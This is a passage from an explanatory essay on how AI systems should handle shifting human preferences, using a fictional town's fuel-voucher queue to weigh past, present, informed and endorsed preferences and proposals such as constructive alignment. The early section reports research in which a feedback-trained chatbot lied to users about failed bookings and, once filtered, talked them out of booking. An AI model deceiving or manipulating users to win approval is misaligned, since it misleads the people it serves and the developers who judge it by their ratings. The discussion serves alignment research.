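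The simulation also favoured the method in other ways. The researchers deliberately gave the recommender an incentive to change its users, and they knew the rule those users followed when choosing between items. Real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and modelling those beliefs would take more varied data.

The baseline is a deeper problem. It is unclear what a chatbot's equivalent of a random feed would be, since a user with no chatbot might ask a friend, search the internet or stay angry. Any baseline also penalises welcome departures from it. If the feuding user makes peace only because of the chatbot, the measure counts this as interference, so the penalty discourages reconciliation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept this conservatism and suggest that large departures should prompt further investigation. The measure seems more useful for that purpose than for judging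 whether the system has done something wrong.

### Better feedback

Developers can also try to stop bad behaviour without changing the objective. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when these examples made up three-quarters of it. The chatbot did better on standard safety tests, which could have given its developer false confidence.

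The researchers then had another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but unexpectedly learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. A filter removes only the conversations it recognises as problematic, so behaviour it misses can still win approval.

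*Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. That would solve the booking problem, because the developer can check whether a ticket exists. It would help less with the quarrel, because a developer could check whether the neighbours are speaking again but not how much the user should have conceded.

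*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback given during a conversation mainly rewards immediate approval, so waiting before asking for a rating seems promising. A user who has lost a friendship may rate last month's advice lower than they did at the time. But a delayed rating, like final reward, comes from a person the advice has helped to change, and the embittered user will still give it a 9. A developer could also ask similar people who have never used the chatbot to rate the conversation. The advice will not have changed them, but they can only guess what the user wanted.

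## Which preferences should count after people have changed

People whom a system has never influenced can help its developer, but after a decade under one allocation rule, a town may have none left. The developer must then decide whether to learn from the preferences residents have now or those they had earlier.

Suppose a council installed a system ten years ago to hand out winter fuel vouchers, and the system has served whoever applied first ever since. Residents apply in person on one morning in November, and the vouchers run out before noon. At the start, 70 households in every 100 wanted the vouchers to go to those in greatest need. Now 75 in every 100 favour first-come, and the council is about to retrain the system on residents' choices. Households have different reasons for their present views:

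| Households | Ten years ago | Now | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | First-come | First-come | They live near the town hall and have always done well from the queue |
| 25 | Need | First-come | They saw the next town spend weeks assessing need with intrusive questions |
| 20 | Need | First-come | They were too ill or too busy to queue, and came to feel that vouchers were not for people like them |
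| 25 | Need | Need | Their view did not change |

Random answering cannot explain a change this large. In the repeated kidney surveys, people departed from their usual answer at most about 20 per cent of the time on average. If every household did that, a town with 30 per cent support for first-come would record 38 per cent support. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some mixture or neither. In this town, 25 households changed their preference because they learned something, and 20 because they gave up.

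### The preferences people held before

Only the earlier preferences are free of the system's influence. Using them also removes any incentive for the system to change people, which is why scoring by initial reward is appealing. On this view, the vouchers should be allocated by need, because households initially preferred that by 70 to 30.

The main objection is that this ignores what people have learned since. The 25 households that watched the next town now have a reason for preferring the queue, and the council would be overruling them based on preferences they no longer hold. Some residents have also died or moved away, and newcomers have no earlier view to count.

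In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are transformative because they both teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what those people care about. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a reason not to freeze preferences, since holding people to their current values may keep them from the experiences through which values often change.

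Earlier circumstances also shaped the preferences people held before the system arrived. Suppose officials had given vouchers to married couples and turned single mothers away, until single mothers stopped expecting any. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that because preferences adapt, a system that follows them may act on data reflecting entrenched discrimination. Using preferences from ten years ago would remove the system's influence, but those preferences would still reflect the officials' decisions.

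### Present preferences and sour grapes

The case for counting present preferences is that the people who hold them have to live with the rule. Adults are usually the best judges of their own lives, and a council that sets aside what 75 per cent of households want needs a very good reason.

*Sour Grapes* (Elster 2016, first published in 1983) discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, meaning that people adjust what they want to what they think they can get. A utilitarian who measures welfare by whether people get what they want would find no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion cannot justify keeping them from him.

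The 20 households that gave up are in the fox's position. If the council counted their earlier view instead of their present one, support for first-come would fall from 75 households to 55. Still, wanting less is not always a sign of sour grapes. A Buddhist who works at giving up desires does so knowingly, whereas the fox's change of mind happens, as Elster puts it, behind his back. A household might likewise think it over, insulate its home and decide to leave the vouchers to others. The council's records would show the same preference for that household as for one that gave up.

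Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, applies the problem to women who have lived with few choices. She considers it most serious when a society is choosing its basic political principles. She proposes instead to guarantee everyone certain central capabilities, such as the ability to live in good health, even if they have stopped asking for them. In the town, this would mean making sure that people can heat their homes.

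Critics call this approach paternalistic because an official who discounts only the views of ill and overworked residents as adapted gives less say to people the queue already excludes. The 30 households near the town hall have also adapted to the rule they grew up with, which suits them, but nobody proposes to discount their views.

Another reply to Nussbaum is that people in hard circumstances may be making the best of a situation they don't prefer, and would choose differently if they could. Where their tastes really have changed, satisfying those tastes may leave them better off than having someone else decide what they ought to want.

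The charge of paternalism is strong when officials propose to remove people's votes, but much weaker when they propose to add an option. The council could offer to deliver vouchers to the 20 households for one winter. If they accept, nobody has overruled them, and the council has learned that their indifference depended on the queue. If they still decline, it has much better evidence that they don't want the vouchers.

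### The preferences people will end up with

One reason to count people's later preferences is that they often judge a change well only after going through it. A child who hates learning to read, for example, is usually glad of it later. The later self also lives with the result for longest. Paul's argument supports this view too, because someone facing a transformative choice cannot fully know what life would be like after it.

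The hard case is a town whose residents would come to accept any rule. Suppose that after ten years under either rule, 80 households in 100 would approve of it. Whichever rule the council picks will then seem to have been the right choice. Elster argues more generally that if preferences adapt without limit, whatever we do will satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy them gives no guidance.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people whose values change should decide by a weighted combination of what their past, present and future selves value. He calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution. Suppose a resident who gave up queuing would rate the two rules from 0 to 10 as follows:

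| | Need | First-come |
|---|---|---|
| Past self | 9 | 2 |
| Present self | 4 | 6 |
| Future self, after living under that rule | 8 | 7 |
| **Total with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3** | **5.7** | **5.9** |
| **Total with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3** | **6.2** | **5.5** |

This weighting avoids giving any one self all the power, but moving a tenth of the weight from the present self to the past self reverses the result. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that it is hard to say what the weights should be, and that the method overlooks what makes these selves one person. Someone who keeps a promise made ten years ago normally regards it as their own.

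Pettigrew's proposal also concerns a person choosing for herself. When a council chooses for her, it must set the weights for someone else's life, and the rule it chooses partly determines which future self she becomes.

### What people would want after informed reflection

A developer might instead aim to learn what people would want if they knew the facts and had time to think. The developer could then accept changes in preferences that come from learning and correct those that come from error. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, students' preferences about their education sometimes rested on mistaken beliefs, and changed when the researchers corrected those beliefs.

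In the town, the 20 households that gave up might return to favouring need once they understood that the vouchers were meant for people like them. First-come would still lead by 55 to 45. Suppose the council already has records that could identify cold homes in a day, without intrusive questions. If the 25 households that watched the next town learned this and changed back too, need would win by 70 to 30. The result therefore depends on which facts the households are told.

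More information also cannot settle every disagreement. Suppose a resident knows all of this and has come to believe, after years in the queue, that help should go to people who make an effort, while another resident with the same facts believes it should go to people who are cold. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but argue that these preferences do not resolve changes of value in which neither the old view nor the new one is better informed.

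Acting on preferences that nobody yet holds is also risky because the council has to predict them, and officials who favour prioritising need may predict that everyone else would too after enough reflection. Real discussions would reduce this risk because residents could reach conclusions the officials did not expect. But people who are too ill or too busy to queue would also struggle to attend.

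### Preferences formed by a process people endorse

Perhaps whether a preference counts should depend on how people came to it, whatever the preference is. This would explain why the council should treat the two groups that moved from need to first-come, first-served in different ways, although they now have the same preferences. One group moved after comparing two ways of running a scheme, and the other after losing hope.

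*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes philosophical discussion, its model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy, from what it calls digital rhetoric. Such rhetoric tends to leave people with views that are less their own, and recommender systems have automated much of it.

A good process makes it more likely that a preference is really the person's own, but it does not make the preference a fair basis for deciding what happens to somebody else. Suppose the residents meet for six evenings, hear all the evidence and decide that vouchers should go only to families who have lived in the town for 20 years. Even if everyone who took part endorses how they reached this view, the newcomers will still be cold because they get no vouchers.

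Good views can also come from a poor process. Many people learned to share because an adult scolded them, long before they understood why. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and that societies often consider this legitimate. A developer who discounted every preference that began in habit or pressure would discount much of people's sense of fairness.

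Asking people whether they endorse the process that changed their preferences does not settle the matter either, because their endorsement can also adapt. A household that gave up may say it learned from the queue not to expect handouts, and be grateful for that. An outsider who rejects this endorsement can again be accused of paternalism.

### Signs of a legitimate change

Several writers have tried to describe a sound process without relying only on endorsement. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), people need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the ability to revise their aims, and a share in governing the systems that structure their choices. Four common requirements are that people know about the influence, that it works through reasons, that they can reverse the change and that they have real alternatives.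 Each has counterexamples in both directions:

| Requirement | Met, but the change is suspect | Not met, but the change seems fine |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A resident knows that an app is praising the queue every day, and gives in because she is tired of arguing | Neighbours grow fonder of one another over years of queuing, without noticing |
| Reasons | A chatbot mentions only true facts, all of them about the faults of assessing need | A child learns to share by habit |
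| Reversibility | A false rumour turns people against assessing need until after the vote, and then fades | A resident who finds a neighbour dead from cold can never again think the queue harmless |
| Real alternatives | A resident could move to a town that allocates by need, but stays because of a lie about it | A resident with nowhere else to go hears both sides and changes her mind |

These counterexamples show that none of the four requirements works as a definition on its own. The requirements are more useful together, because a change that meets all of them is harder to fake. For example, the one-sided chatbot would have less effect on a resident who had lived under both rules. But the residents who voted to exclude newcomers could meet all four requirements, so the list cannot replace a judgement about fairness.

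Measuring how much a system changes people's views is no substitute for this kind of inquiry. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. They also cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. A developer who measured only the size of these changes would have no basis for welcoming one and worrying about the other.

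### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal, which they call constructive alignment, accepts that AI systems will influence preferences and tries to set limits on how. A system would still try to improve people's wellbeing, but only by means that satisfy five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
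- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject the path their life has taken when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** on average, the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

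The proposal also distinguishes what a trained system does from how its designers present choices. The council's software may determine which applications succeed, but officials decided that residents must apply in person on a single morning. The distinction matters for responsibility because better software would not remove the queue's influence.

To see how the constraints would work, suppose support for first-come would stay at 30 per cent without the system but rises by 4.5 percentage points a year with it. The gap from the baseline would be 4.5 points after one year, 9 after two and 13.5 after three, so a limit of 10 points would be broken in the third year. Another limit applies to the sum of the yearly gaps, which would reach 247.5 after ten years.

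Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each gap as a limit on speed, but their formula restricts how far preferences can be from the baseline at any time. It would therefore allow a jump of nine points in the first month. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each gap with the one before.

More seriously, sour grapes can satisfy most of the constraints. The households that gave up have less inner conflict than before, because they no longer want something they cannot get. Looking back, they may endorse what happened. They are also right that they will never reach the front of the queue, so there is no factual error to correct. Bounded influence would detect the change in their preferences, but would not distinguish it from the change in the 25 households that learned something.

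Empowerment seems the most helpful constraint here, because it would favour keeping another way to get vouchers while the council is unsure what people want. But it is the one constraint for which Kanwal and Tran give no formula. They also leave open the other limits and the choice of baseline, and they concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. In such cases a system may need to intervene to protect people's agency, but someone has to identify the harm first.

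Their suggestion that requirements should grow with a system's influence is sensible. A system that decides who gets help with heating might need a model of how residents' values will develop over ten years, but one that chooses the wording of reminder letters does not.

### Norms for the job

Perhaps the council should stop looking for the right version of people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles. They say everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. A good assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what its user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, leaves room for the user's values to change, and respects other people.

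For a system that hands out public help, suitable norms might include publishing the rule, treating similar cases alike, explaining refusals and ensuring that everyone eligible can apply. The last norm rules out a queue that ill residents cannot join, even if they have become content with it. None of the tests based on preferences could guarantee that.

The change would be smaller than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators already judge replies against standards of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still let systems learn preferences for limited tasks, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade cost against quality. In the town, residents' preferences could determine the office's opening hours, and their answers about other matters would be evidence for writing good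 norms.

Norms can also protect people whom a majority would outvote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, in line with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that rules should be ones nobody could reasonably reject. Someone too ill to queue could reasonably reject a first-come, first-served rule. This is true even if she has stopped complaining, because the test concerns her reasons, whether or not she voices them.

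Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention giving more influence to the people a decision harms most, who tend to know most about its effects. This is difficult in the town, because these are also the residents whose wants have shrunk the most. People who have got used to a cold house can still report its temperature accurately, so the council could partly address the problem by asking these residents how often their homes were cold and whether they could have reached the town hall, as well as which rule they prefer.

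Klockmann and colleagues also favour explicit ethical guidelines, because sharing the training made the dictators in their experiment more selfish. They add that this leaves democracies with the difficult question of how citizens should help design machines that will decide for them.

### Who writes the norms, and for how long

An obvious objection is that the norms still depend on somebody's preferences. If the town negotiated them today, the 75 households that favour first-come, first-served could make that rule part of the system's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim to avoid this problem, since they say society will have to decide collectively what good assistance means.

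Negotiating a norm does more to remove selfish reasons than adding up choices does. People must propose a rule for everyone and defend it to those who would lose by it, so "I live near the town hall" will not persuade many others. Negotiation helps much less with a belief that everyone has absorbed. If the whole town, including the people who cannot queue, now thinks that queuing shows who deserves help, open negotiation may well produce the same rule.

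Fixed norms can also preserve the errors of their time. Suppose the council had written its norms 70 years ago and reserved the vouchers for households with a working man. The system would still be refusing widows long after residents had changed their minds. The assistants modelled by Tomašev and colleagues have a similar lag. Their model also allows for sudden shocks, such as a new technology or an ecological crisis, so a review every ten years might come too late.

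People therefore need a way to challenge the norms. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that consequential decisions must be open to challenge through recognised procedures, and treats this as a requirement for any acceptable system, however much it reduces efficiency. In the voucher example, a resident who was refused a voucher could appeal, and enough similar appeals could prompt a review of the rule itself.

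A review will still draw on the opinions of people who have lived under the current rule. To find out how far habit explains those opinions, the council could divide the town in two. One half would have three winters of first-come followed by three of allocation by need, and the other half would have the reverse. If each half then preferred the rule it had lived under most recently, the answers would mainly reflect habit, and the council would have to decide on other grounds. If both halves preferred allocation by need, the order of the rules could not explain that preference. The trial would take six winters, and in each one half the town would live under the worse rule.
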